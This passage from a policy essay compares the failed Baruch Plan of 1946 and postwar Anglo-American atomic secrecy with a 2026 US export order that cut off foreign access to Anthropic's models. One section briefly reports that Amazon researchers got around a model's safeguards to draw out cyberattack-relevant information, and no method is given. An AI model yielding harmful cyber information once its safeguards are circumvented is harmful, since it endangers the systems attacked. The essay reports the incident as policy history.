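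A leader would also have to believe that racing is dangerous. If racing destroyed nothing in the example, it would be worth 80 to Washington and 20 to Beijing, and they would have no gain to divide. Bostrom similarly says that overwhelming evidence of the danger might lead even great powers to hold back.

The example also assumes that the winner keeps its word. A United States that had promised China 30 and then won could keep all 100. I think this is the best reason for settling terms early, and it would hold even if everyone knew who would win. Kill switches and divided weights have to be in place before one country is strong enough to refuse them.

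MacAskill thinks an international project is more likely if American leaders come to expect an intelligence explosion, because they would make larger sacrifices and other countries would make more serious threats. But he thinks they will more likely see AI as about as important as electricity or the internet, in which case few of them would give up control of it. Leaders who did expect an intelligence explosion might by then also have a firm view about who was going to win. He suggests working out the details now, so that governments have a text to start from if the political mood suddenly changes.

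## Will a leading government offer terms its rival can accept? The Baruch Plan, 1945–1949

Aschenbrenner's plan depends on a leading country offering to share what it has built. There is one close precedent for such an offer. In 1945 only the United States had the atomic bomb, which it had built in a secret national project. In June 1946 it formally proposed to hand the technology over to an international body. The Soviet Union didn't accept, and it tested its own bomb in August 1949.

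*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021) is the fullest study of the episode with AI in mind. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that it is a single case, which one large shock could have turned another way, so they focus less on how the talks ended than on how officials formed and changed their beliefs. They rely mostly on American history because historians have written much less about the Soviet side.

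### Stimson's advice

In December 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson advised Roosevelt to hold out for a "real quid pro quo", such as a more liberal Soviet government, before sharing atomic information with Moscow. He still wanted such a concession in July 1945, when the United States tested its first bomb, but by September he had changed his mind.

Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, wrote that the bomb would not work as a lever for changing the Soviet system, and that Moscow would resent any attempt to use it as one. If the Americans went on negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would trust them less and work harder on a bomb of their own. He admitted that an early approach might help Moscow get the bomb a little sooner. But he thought it mattered much less whether the Soviets took four years or twenty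 than whether they were willing partners by the time they succeeded. (They took four.)

He proposed that the United States stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. The United States would also lock up its existing bombs, provided that all three countries agreed not to use one in war without the consent of the other two. They might also share the civilian benefits of atomic energy. He cared most that the proposal come from Washington, with British backing, because he expected Moscow to ignore anything that came out of a conference full of small countries. France, China and the United Nations could join later.

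Stimson's terms included no inspectors and no penalties, and Zaidi and Dafoe consider the idea poorly thought through. When the cabinet discussed it that month, some members thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb. Robert Patterson, the acting secretary of war, later supported him in a memorandum to President Truman. But in surveys that September, about 70 percent of Americans didn't want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 percent thought other countries would soon have it.

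Stimson presented his memorandum just before he retired. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that this freed him to back an idealistic policy at little risk to himself, and advise people who want such policies to look for officials about to leave office.

Secretary of State James Byrnes, who had taken a harder line, changed his mind for a different reason. He noticed that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. In Moscow in December 1945, he proposed international control in stages, based on a plan by Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research. Bush's plan began with scientific exchange, moved on to inspection, and ended with the United States converting its bombs to peaceful uses. Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Washington had approached Moscow directly, as Stimson had wanted, but it then moved the substantive negotiation into the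 kind of forum he had warned against. Byrnes had also left skeptical members of Congress out of his plans, and they began undermining him.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who had chaired the Tennessee Valley Authority. A group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did most of the drafting and finished in March.

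The consultants thought inspection alone would fail, because inspectors would have to work out whether each nationally owned uranium plant was secretly serving a weapons program. They wanted an Atomic Development Authority to own every uranium mine and every dangerous plant in the world. Nobody would need to prove what a national enrichment plant was for, because having one would break the rules. The Authority would also do its own research, including on explosives, so that it could recognize cheating. Governments could still run power stations and laboratories under license.

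The Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no government would hold all of them if the system collapsed. If a government seized the plants on its soil, the seizure would warn the others that it meant to make bombs.

The plan relied partly on "denaturing", mixing an extra isotope into reactor fuel to make it hard to use in a bomb. Other scientists attacked the idea almost at once, and it never worked as the consultants had hoped. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a technology is easier to control when its dangerous and productive uses are easy to separate.

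Even so, the plan was very ambitious for an official proposal, and Zaidi and Dafoe find it amazing that the debate got as far as it did. They attribute this to fear of the bomb, memory of the recent war, and the prestige of the scientists who campaigned for it.

The transition chapter of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) divides the American monopoly into knowledge and physical facilities. The United States would have to share some theoretical knowledge early so that other governments could understand what they were discussing. The consultants thought this might save a rival a year or so, or no time at all. The United States would keep its bombs, the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and the Los Alamos laboratory until later stages, on a schedule that governments would negotiate. The only step the consultants fixed in advance was the first, giving the Authority control of raw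 materials.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report also assured American readers that if the plan broke down partway, the United States would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". The report leaked that same month, so Soviet officials could read this assurance too.

### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. According to the official history on OSTI's *international control* page, his one major change concerned enforcement. Acheson and Lilienthal had deliberately avoided mentioning punishment so as not to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

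Baruch presented his version to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. It called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946) and would have barred the five great powers from using their Security Council vetoes to protect a country that had broken the agreement. Baruch wanted as little interference as possible with private business, and Zaidi and Dafoe point out that his version moved mining and refining from the Authority back to private industry.

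The Acheson–Lilienthal report had already put raw materials first and American disarmament last, and it gave no date at which the United States would stop making bombs. Critics usually also fault Baruch for this order. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) lists among his significant terms that the United States would start destroying its bombs only after the plan was in force, and Zaidi and Dafoe object that he made a survey of Soviet resources the first step. Moscow would have had much the same complaint about the Acheson–Lilienthal version, though Baruch's sounded harsher and spelled out the conditions.

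The argument over the veto was also less important than it looked. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if the control system broke down, cooperation in the United Nations would break down too, and a veto would hardly matter. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, argued in September 1946 that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they thought necessary, including by going to war. By then Baruch had told Americans that the veto was a central issue, which made it hard for him to back down. The Soviets had reasons to keep the veto, because Washington's friends dominated the United Nations. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that any controlling organization would be "in reality, probably… American".

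### Gromyko's reply

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying all existing ones within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would organize the exchange of scientific information and see that countries kept the agreement, and the Council's permanent members would keep their veto.

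Only the United States had bombs to destroy. Under the Soviet proposal, it would have given them up within three months, before anyone knew whether the committees could catch a country building new ones. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians don't think Moscow expected Washington to accept. The proposal was good propaganda, and the talks might also reveal something about the American program.

### Who had to go first

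The American plans left the exact stages to be settled in the treaty, so the middle of the sequence below is approximate.

| Stage | What Moscow gives up | What Washington gives up | Moscow's risk if the plan stops here | Washington's risk if the plan stops here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating the treaty | Very little | Enough theory for others to follow the proposals | The Americans have gone on making bombs during the talks | The Soviets finish their bomb a little sooner |
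| Surveying and controlling uranium and thorium | The location of its ore, and access for foreign inspectors | The same information about its own ore | The Americans know where to attack and still have all their bombs | Its secret effort to buy up the world's best uranium becomes known |
| Placing dangerous plants under the Authority | The right to build its own | Oak Ridge, Hanford and much of its know-how | It depends on a body it expects Americans to run | A government could seize a plant and, by Baruch's estimate, make a bomb within 12 months |
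| Ending bomb production and disposing of bombs | Nothing more | Its arsenal | Americans still have the experience to rebuild quickly | It has no answer to the larger Soviet army, or to a bomb Moscow has hidden |

Under the plan, Moscow would take its greatest risk at the second stage and Washington at the last. Wallace compared this to a card game in which Moscow held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. Washington was asking to see both, and then, in his words, "we will decide whether we want to continue to play the game".

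Invented numbers can illustrate how much trust this required. Suppose the completed plan is worth 10 to Moscow, building its own bomb is worth 6, and opening up only to have Washington walk away is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that Washington will follow through, opening up is worth 10*p*, so Moscow should agree only if *p* is above 60 percent. Under Gromyko's plan, Washington has to trust Moscow instead. Suppose the completed plan is worth 10 to Washington, keeping the monopoly is worth 7, and disarming and then discovering a Soviet bomb is worth 0. Washington would have to be more than 70 percent sure that Moscow would comply.

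Smaller steps need less trust. If a broken promise at the first step would still leave Moscow with 5, agreeing is worth 10*p* + 5(1 − *p*), which is more than 6 once *p* passes 20 percent. Negotiators often try to divide concessions this way, but that would have been hard here because Moscow couldn't take back the information once foreign inspectors had mapped Soviet mines and plants. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have given the Americans enough information to reassure them without Stalin seeing it as a threat to his country's survival.

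### The talks after Bikini

In July 1946, a few weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. Zaidi and Dafoe mention the tests as an example of rivalry between the American armed services, each of which wanted more influence over atomic weapons. If so, Washington may not have meant the tests as a message to Moscow, but the Soviets were likely to take them as one. A government that gives its armed forces a new weapon also gives them reasons to show it off, even at diplomatically awkward moments. The tests probably had little effect on Stalin, since he had ordered a bomb of his own almost a year earlier.

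By mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up on an agreement and was negotiating mainly so that the public would blame Moscow for the failure. A Soviet spy scandal the previous winter, a dispute over Iran and a growing fear of Soviet expansion had weakened support for one. Scientists might have pushed back harder, but that year they put more energy into the law that would govern atomic energy at home.

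In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes Soviet cables from the autumn that show a similar concern with appearances. On 12 October, Skobel'tsyn warned Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. At the end of the month, Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day, Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan at the United Nations, warning that the other side might answer atomic bombs with its own, "and perhaps something else".

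On 7 November Molotov suggested adding permanent inspection bodies to the Soviet proposal, and Stalin approved two days later. The bodies would sit within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. Holloway thinks it made sense for Stalin to criticize Baruch while offering an alternative that sounded reasonable, because Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its atomic monopoly. He doesn't read the cables as evidence that Stalin wanted a deal.

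The commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Carnegie Endowment (2005) gives the date as 31 December 1946. The vote did not settle the matter, because the report went to the Security Council, where the Soviets could block it.

In March 1947 the Council asked for a second report, but by the middle of that year Oppenheimer was urging the American delegate to withdraw from the talks. In November 1948 the two sides were still arguing about the order of concessions. According to a draft directive to Soviet diplomats from that month, listed in Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, limits on atomic production were useless without a ban on the weapons. The Soviet test nine months later surprised most American intelligence and military planners. Some officials had been so sure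 of the American lead that they opposed setting up a program to detect Soviet tests.

### Did the monopoly spoil the offer?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each strong enough to produce it. Better-organized and better-informed policymaking probably wouldn't have changed the result. The Baruch Plan is therefore a weak test of whether a national project helps or hinders later sharing, but the record does show some of the monopoly's effects on American thinking.

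American officials were in no hurry because they expected the monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. He was secretly trying to buy up the world's uranium, and in December 1945 claimed to control 97 percent of its output, but he couldn't reveal this to people who questioned his estimate. Vannevar Bush and the chemist James Conant had written in 1944 that other countries could catch up in four years. They and the physicist Leo Szilard disagreed with Groves, but secrecy rules limited what they could say, and Truman believed Groves.

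The mistake affected the American terms. In the example, keeping the monopoly is worth 7 to Washington, but that figure should be higher if the monopoly would last twenty years and lower if it would last four. Someone who believed Bush and Conant might have seen that the United States was risking very little, since the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would take years to carry out and the American bombs would go last. Baruch and his advisers preferred no deal to a compromise because they expected the United States to stay far ahead for decades.

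The same secrecy led officials to overestimate the arsenal. A January 1946 war plan called for 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal gave him the real number in 1947. By the end of 1948 the United States had 50.

An arsenal of that size couldn't force Stalin to sign anything. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to use atomic bombs on Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. The philosopher Bertrand Russell also called for threatening war. Zaidi and Dafoe think Washington held back because the public was tired of war, the country had few bombs and poor intelligence on where to drop them, and officials were overconfident about the American lead. The monopoly therefore made the Americans comfortable without an agreement, even though it gave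 them little power to compel one.

### Would Stalin have accepted anything?

Stalin launched a crash program to build the bomb in August 1945, the month of the Hiroshima bombing, and historians generally think he was unlikely to accept any form of international control. He didn't seem to fear an arms race. He saw scientific exchange as a way to get American secrets and firmly opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet territory. Holloway reports that Gromyko, forty years later, was sure Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

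His program was also able to catch up. Zaidi and Dafoe cite a calculation by Carl Shulman that the Soviet economy in 1946, despite war damage, was about 14 times the cost of the Manhattan Project. Soviet scientists had information from spies and could read the Smyth Report, an official account of how the Americans had built the bomb. Washington published it days after Hiroshima, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. Groves had supported publication because he wanted to justify the money he had spent and set limits on what people could discuss.

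Gromyko added, however, that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If that belief was why Stalin refused, the two governments may have been in something like a trust dilemma, and a believable American promise might have changed his mind. If he would have wanted a bomb whatever Truman did, no American offer could have worked. The second explanation fits better with his attitude to inspectors and to science. But one sentence from a retired diplomat is too little evidence to decide between them, and Stalin's order came before anyone had made him an offer.

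Neither government was sincere for much of 1946, though this wasn't true of everyone involved. Oppenheimer and his colleagues seem to have believed that their plan could work, and Truman was interested enough to let it become policy. Baruch was at best weakly committed. One historian thinks he may have designed his version as propaganda, and Oppenheimer called it "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that "realists", their word for officials who put national power first, can give a radical proposal the backing it needs and then drop it as soon as circumstances change.

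Insincerity was also partly a result of the other problems. Once each side expected the other to refuse, it had little to gain from the talks except good publicity.

Zaidi and Dafoe list a few unlikely changes that might have produced an agreement. One is rough equality in both nuclear and conventional forces, which would have made it easier to find a bargain that required equal sacrifices from both sides. This counts against taking a lead first and negotiating afterwards. Another is a Soviet Union willing to settle for junior status. Aschenbrenner's proposal depends on China doing something similar, by recognizing that it has lost the AI race. In 1946 the Soviet Union had no bomb and the war had just destroyed much of its industry, but it didn't think it had lost to the United States.

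### Bohr's advice to speak first

The physicist Niels Bohr wanted the Americans to discuss international control with Moscow before they had a bomb. He told Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August that they should inform the Soviets about the project and start those talks, because he expected an arms race otherwise.

Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Bohr came away from Roosevelt thinking he had made an impression, but he had mostly made the president wonder whether he was a security risk. In September Roosevelt and Churchill agreed between themselves how their countries would handle the bomb after the war. Bush complained to Conant that Roosevelt had thought the matter "only part way through" (Atomic Archive, *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, 1944).

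The United States would have lost little by taking Bohr's advice. Soviet spies were already at work on the Manhattan Project, so Moscow would have learned less from an announcement than Churchill feared. Telling the Soviets would also have removed a grievance, since they were American allies and had to find out for themselves. In 1944 neither government had a stockpile or generals who had made plans for one.

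But Bohr never worked out the hard parts. His memorandum for Roosevelt recommended a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but it didn't cover stages, verification or the disposal of plants and weapons. An early conversation would not have changed Stalin's suspicion of foreign inspectors either. The best argument for one is that it would have given both sides more time. After Hiroshima, American officials tried to design a plan in a few months while also dealing with a defeated Japan and the reconstruction of Europe, and Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb.

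Oppenheimer came to regret that the Americans hadn't dealt with Moscow directly at the highest level, and that they had preached openness while guarding their secrets. Stimson had warned them against both. The offer he proposed in September 1945 would have come after Stalin had started his program, so it probably would not have stopped him. But Washington might have learned much earlier, and with less harm, whether Stalin was open to any terms at all.

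### If companies had built the bomb

The first difference Zaidi and Dafoe list between AI and atomic energy is that private companies are developing AI. Governments paid for and controlled early nuclear technology, and its economic value was unclear in the 1940s, so a private bomb is hard to imagine. But if American companies had built and owned it, one general could hardly have controlled the facts as tightly. More people would have known how many bombs there were, and more engineers could have said openly that the Soviets were only a few years behind. Washington might then have valued its monopoly more realistically and offered better terms.

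On the other hand, Truman could propose to hand over Oak Ridge and Hanford because the government owned them. If the plants had been private, he would have had to buy out the owners or force them to give up the plants, and they would have lobbied against it. Baruch's version suggests they might have won concessions, since he gave the mines and refineries back to private industry even though no company stood to lose a bomb plant. Companies would also have wanted to sell reactors abroad, which would have spread uranium and know-how around the world before any Authority existed to control them.

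Private ownership of the American bomb program probably wouldn't have changed Stalin's decision much, because he ordered his own crash program in August 1945, the month the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

AI already has many developers and customers, and its basic techniques are widely known. Zaidi and Dafoe expect this to make AI less secret than the bomb was, and controls on it harder to verify. A national project that moved frontier AI into classified facilities would bring back some of the conditions of 1946, such as officials being unable to check what they are told about their country's lead. Verification would still be hard, because the chips and the underlying science would remain spread around the world.

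## Does secrecy outlast its reason? The Atomic Energy Act and allied access

The secrecy that kept Truman from knowing the size of his own arsenal also shut out Britain, which had helped build the bomb. Aschenbrenner takes the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as his model for bringing allies into an American AI project, but the United States ended that cooperation within a year of the end of the war, and Britain did not regain access for another twelve years.

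### What Britain thought it had been promised

In 1941 a British committee concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible and sent its report to the Americans, who were then less sure. By early 1943 the Americans were ahead and had decided to tell the British only what they could use during the war. No law required this, but James Conant and other officials didn't want Britain to build a postwar industry on research that American taxpayers had paid for. Churchill complained to Roosevelt for months, and at Quebec that August they agreed to restore the exchange of information.

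Besides making promises about using the bomb, Roosevelt and Churchill set up a committee of Americans, Britons and a Canadian to oversee the joint work. Churchill gave up any postwar commercial advantage beyond what Roosevelt considered fair. British scientists then went to Los Alamos and other sites. In September 1944 the two leaders initialled a further note saying that "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it. The American copy was lost in Roosevelt's files, reportedly because someone thought the code name Tube Alloys referred to a naval matter.

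The consent clause worked once, as a formality. In July 1945 the British recorded their agreement to the use of the bomb against Japan.

But all of this rested on private understandings between two leaders. Roosevelt had never shown them to Congress, and by the end of the war he was dead and Churchill was out of office. In November 1945 Truman and the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, signed a short statement with Canada in favor of "full and effective cooperation". When Attlee asked for help building an atomic plant, Truman answered in April 1946 that the statement didn't oblige him to give any. His refusal came more than three months before Congress barred such help by law.

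### Civilian control and tighter secrecy

In October 1945 Congress took up a bill, drafted in the War Department, that would have let military officers run the new atomic commission and punished leaks harshly. Scientists from the Manhattan Project lobbied against it. Senator Brien McMahon offered a rival bill that put civilians in charge and included a section on the "dissemination" of information.

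The scientists won the fight over who would be in charge. Then, in February 1946, the Soviet spy scandal in Canada became public, and it turned out to involve a British physicist. McMahon's committee rewrote the section on information and renamed it "control of information". Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

The Act set up an Atomic Energy Commission under five civilians and gave it ownership of nearly all fissionable material and the plants that made it. Few American nationalizations have been as complete. The Act also created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, unless the Commission decided that publication was safe. Ordinary documents become classified when an official decides to make them secret, but Restricted Data is secret from the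 moment anyone writes it down or thinks of it, so lawyers call it "born secret". Anyone who passed it on to help a foreign nation could go to prison for twenty years, and Congress made no exception for allies.

Congress went further with industrial uses of atomic energy, banning all exchange with other countries until it declared that "effective and enforceable international safeguards" were in place. The ban was temporary in principle, since sharing would resume once the world had agreed on control, but it made Britain's access to American reactor research depend on the Baruch talks, which Moscow could block. When the talks failed, the condition could not be met, and the law had no other way to restore an ally's access.

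McMahon and most of his colleagues didn't know about the Quebec Agreement. Acheson told a congressional committee about it in May 1947, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg was among those appalled that a foreign government had a veto over American use of the bomb. In January 1948, less than four and a half years after the agreement was signed, Britain gave up the veto and let the United States take two years' output of uranium from the Belgian Congo. In return, Britain got information on nine limited subjects.

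Churchill showed McMahon the text of the Quebec Agreement in 1952, and the senator reportedly said he would never have passed the Act if he had seen it. That may be too generous to Congress, since its reaction in 1947 suggests that it might just as easily have demanded an end to the agreement had it learned of it earlier.

### Twelve years to repair

In January 1947 Attlee and a handful of ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb. Britain had a good start because William Penney and other British veterans of Los Alamos remembered much of the work done there. Britain tested the bomb off Australia in October 1952.

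By 1949 the Truman administration wanted a closer partnership, and it opened talks that autumn, soon after the Soviet test. The talks collapsed after British police arrested Klaus Fuchs in February 1950. Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos as part of the British mission, had passed bomb secrets to Moscow. This is the clearest case of secrecy blocking a government that was willing to share. Truman's officials would have had to ask Congress to relax the law for the country whose scientist had just confessed.

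Eisenhower signed a new Atomic Energy Act in August 1954. It let private companies own reactors under license and let the government cooperate with other countries on civilian atomic energy. Allies could learn enough about the size and effects of American weapons for military planning, but they couldn't have the designs. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and in November Britain tested a hydrogen bomb. The following July, Congress allowed the sharing of weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own, which in practice meant Britain. The two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement the next day.

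| Event | Date | Time from the 1946 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec Agreement | August 1943 | 3 years before |
| Atomic Energy Act | August 1946 | |
| Britain decides to build a bomb | January 1947 | 5 months |
| Britain gives up its say over American use | January 1948 | 1 year 5 months |
| First Soviet test | August 1949 | 3 years 1 month |
| First British test | October 1952 | 6 years 2 months |
| New Atomic Energy Act reopens civilian cooperation | August 1954 | 8 years 1 month |
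| Mutual Defence Agreement reopens weapons cooperation | July 1958 | 11 years 11 months |

If the United States shut Britain out to protect its nuclear monopoly, that reason ended with the Soviet test, and the policy lasted almost nine years longer. The secrecy still had some justification, since the United States was by then working on hydrogen bombs and Fuchs had given Congress good reason to doubt British security. But the 1958 terms were perverse, because Britain qualified for American designs by building the weapon that the law was supposed to keep from spreading, and an ally that had chosen not to build one would not have qualified.

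### What the government did release

The government released some nuclear research despite classification. The Smyth Report came out within days of Hiroshima, and that autumn General Groves asked a committee under the physicist Richard Tolman to sort the Manhattan Project's wartime research into what the government could publish at once, what should wait, and what should stay secret. Officials were releasing papers before the Commission took over in 1947. The 1954 Act required the Commission to continually review what it kept secret, and in 1955 American, Soviet and European scientists exchanged a lot of reactor data at a conference in Geneva. In 1958 the United States declassified its fusion research.

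The government gained something from each release, such as publicity for American reactors at the Geneva conference. None of the releases revealed a bomb design. The Americans chose what to release and when, and an ally that needed particular information couldn't make them publish it.

Civilian control also didn't protect the Commission from politicians who regarded everything atomic as a weapon. In 1947 it began sending radioactive isotopes to foreign researchers over the objections of one of its own members, Lewis Strauss. Two years later it had to defend a tiny shipment to Norway in congressional hearings.

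### Eighteen days in June 2026

Something similar has since happened to privately owned AI. In April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected organizations access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. In June it released Fable 5, a version with safeguards for general use. Four days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

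This was an export control, which limits who may use or receive a technology. The government didn't classify the models, but the effect on a foreign engineer at Anthropic was much the same, because American export law treats showing a controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

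Both were a stretch. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although three advisory opinions it issued between 2009 and 2014 pointed the other way and a bill to give it power over remote access was still pending in Congress. The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada soon sued. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

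Congress debated atomic secrecy for ten months before it shut out the British, whereas in 2026 one cabinet secretary shut out every ally by letter.

Anthropic's letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that somebody had shown officials a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, traces the decision to talks with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon researchers had reportedly got Fable 5 to give out information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic, which had an obvious commercial interest in playing down the problem, replied that the technique had found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

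A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic may also have contributed to the June order. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year for insisting on limits to the military use of its models, and *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) calls the order the latest in a series of hostile actions. But the administration also asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), so officials seem to have been worried about the technology as well as the company.

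### How the allies took it

Before the order, about 150 organizations in more than fifteen countries had been using Mythos 5 to check hospitals, power grids and water systems for weaknesses, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. The order ended their access overnight. At the G7 meeting in France that Monday, Emmanuel Macron warned the other leaders that American companies would suffer too if Washington could cut off access from one day to the next, and Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, shared his concern. The European Union called the cutoff proof that the bloc needed "technological sovereignty", as Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7* reports.

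Britain was treated no better than other countries. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend asking for one and was told there was "zero chance". Starmer's spokesman denied that the government had asked. An American official told the New York Post that exceptions would make no sense even for G7 allies.

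Diplomats talked with Lutnick at the summit about a "trusted partner" status for countries or companies but reached no agreement. Clubic points out that Washington would have decided who qualified and could have withdrawn the status at will. Brussels ended up negotiating with the White House to restore access to an American company's product for its own cybersecurity agency, among others.

Britain could cite a signed agreement when it complained in 1946, but the allies in 2026 had only contracts with Anthropic, which the company couldn't honor against an order from its own government.

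Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. American operators of critical infrastructure were the first organizations to get the model back. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and the next day Fable 5 was available worldwide again. The suspension had lasted 18 days.

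Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which Lutnick said he lifted the restrictions because of the department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. By then Anthropic had added guardrails against the technique that Amazon's researchers had found and had agreed to work with the government on testing standards. More than 120 specialists had also written to the department to object, and the lawsuit was pending. Allied anger probably mattered less, because Washington refused exemptions at the summit and restored access to American organizations first.

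The damage to trust may last longer. Brookings (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the EU official in charge of technological sovereignty, calling the cutoff "another wake-up call", and reports that 46 countries were already putting public money into some 135 AI projects of their own. Many of these projects began before June, and few will produce a frontier model. But the countries funding them have the same urge Attlee had to build their own, and Britain's bomb shows that an ally can succeed.

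### Britain's testers, chips and foreign staff

Washington soon treated Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models for dangerous abilities, in a similar way. Anthropic left the institute out of testing for Mythos 5.1, which it launched on 1 September. It had never done this with an earlier model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, news emerged that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

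By 12 October Britain had persuaded Washington to reverse the policy. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that the institute could test the latest models, but he added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

It would be hard to hold Washington to the new arrangement. Its framework for reviewing models was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders couldn't tell whether it barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Quebec Agreement failed partly because the people who wrote the Atomic Energy Act hadn't seen it. Now an ally could break American rules without having seen them.

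The main published rule on foreign access since June concerns computing power. Commerce's rule of 16 November requires a license before exporters send advanced chips to any data center that will give companies based in China, and in about twenty other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power, which TechCrunch put at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Exporters also need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for American companies that meet reporting requirements, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The same rule formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had covered model weights but was never enforced. The November rule does not restore the June controls on models, but exporters now need a license to ship chips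 to a Brazilian company because of what others might do with them.

Washington doesn't appear to have required AI companies to employ only cleared staff. According to Gold, somebody floated a ban on foreigners working on the most capable models while officials were preparing the June executive order, but it never reached a draft. Pressure for similar restrictions has grown since October, when the Justice Department accused a Saudi engineer at OpenAI of planting a recorder in a conference room. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that the advocacy group Humans First now wants more scrutiny of foreign employees. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) proposes checking people according to the risk each one presents, so that the labs can go on hiring abroad. The British mission at Los Alamos shows the difficulty with either approach, since it included both excellent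 physicists and Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union.

### Ownership or the fear of a weapon

The June order shows that a government can deny its allies access to a model it doesn't own. Officials only had to decide that the model was a weapon. Public ownership doesn't produce secrecy on its own either, as Apollo and the Tennessee Valley Authority show.

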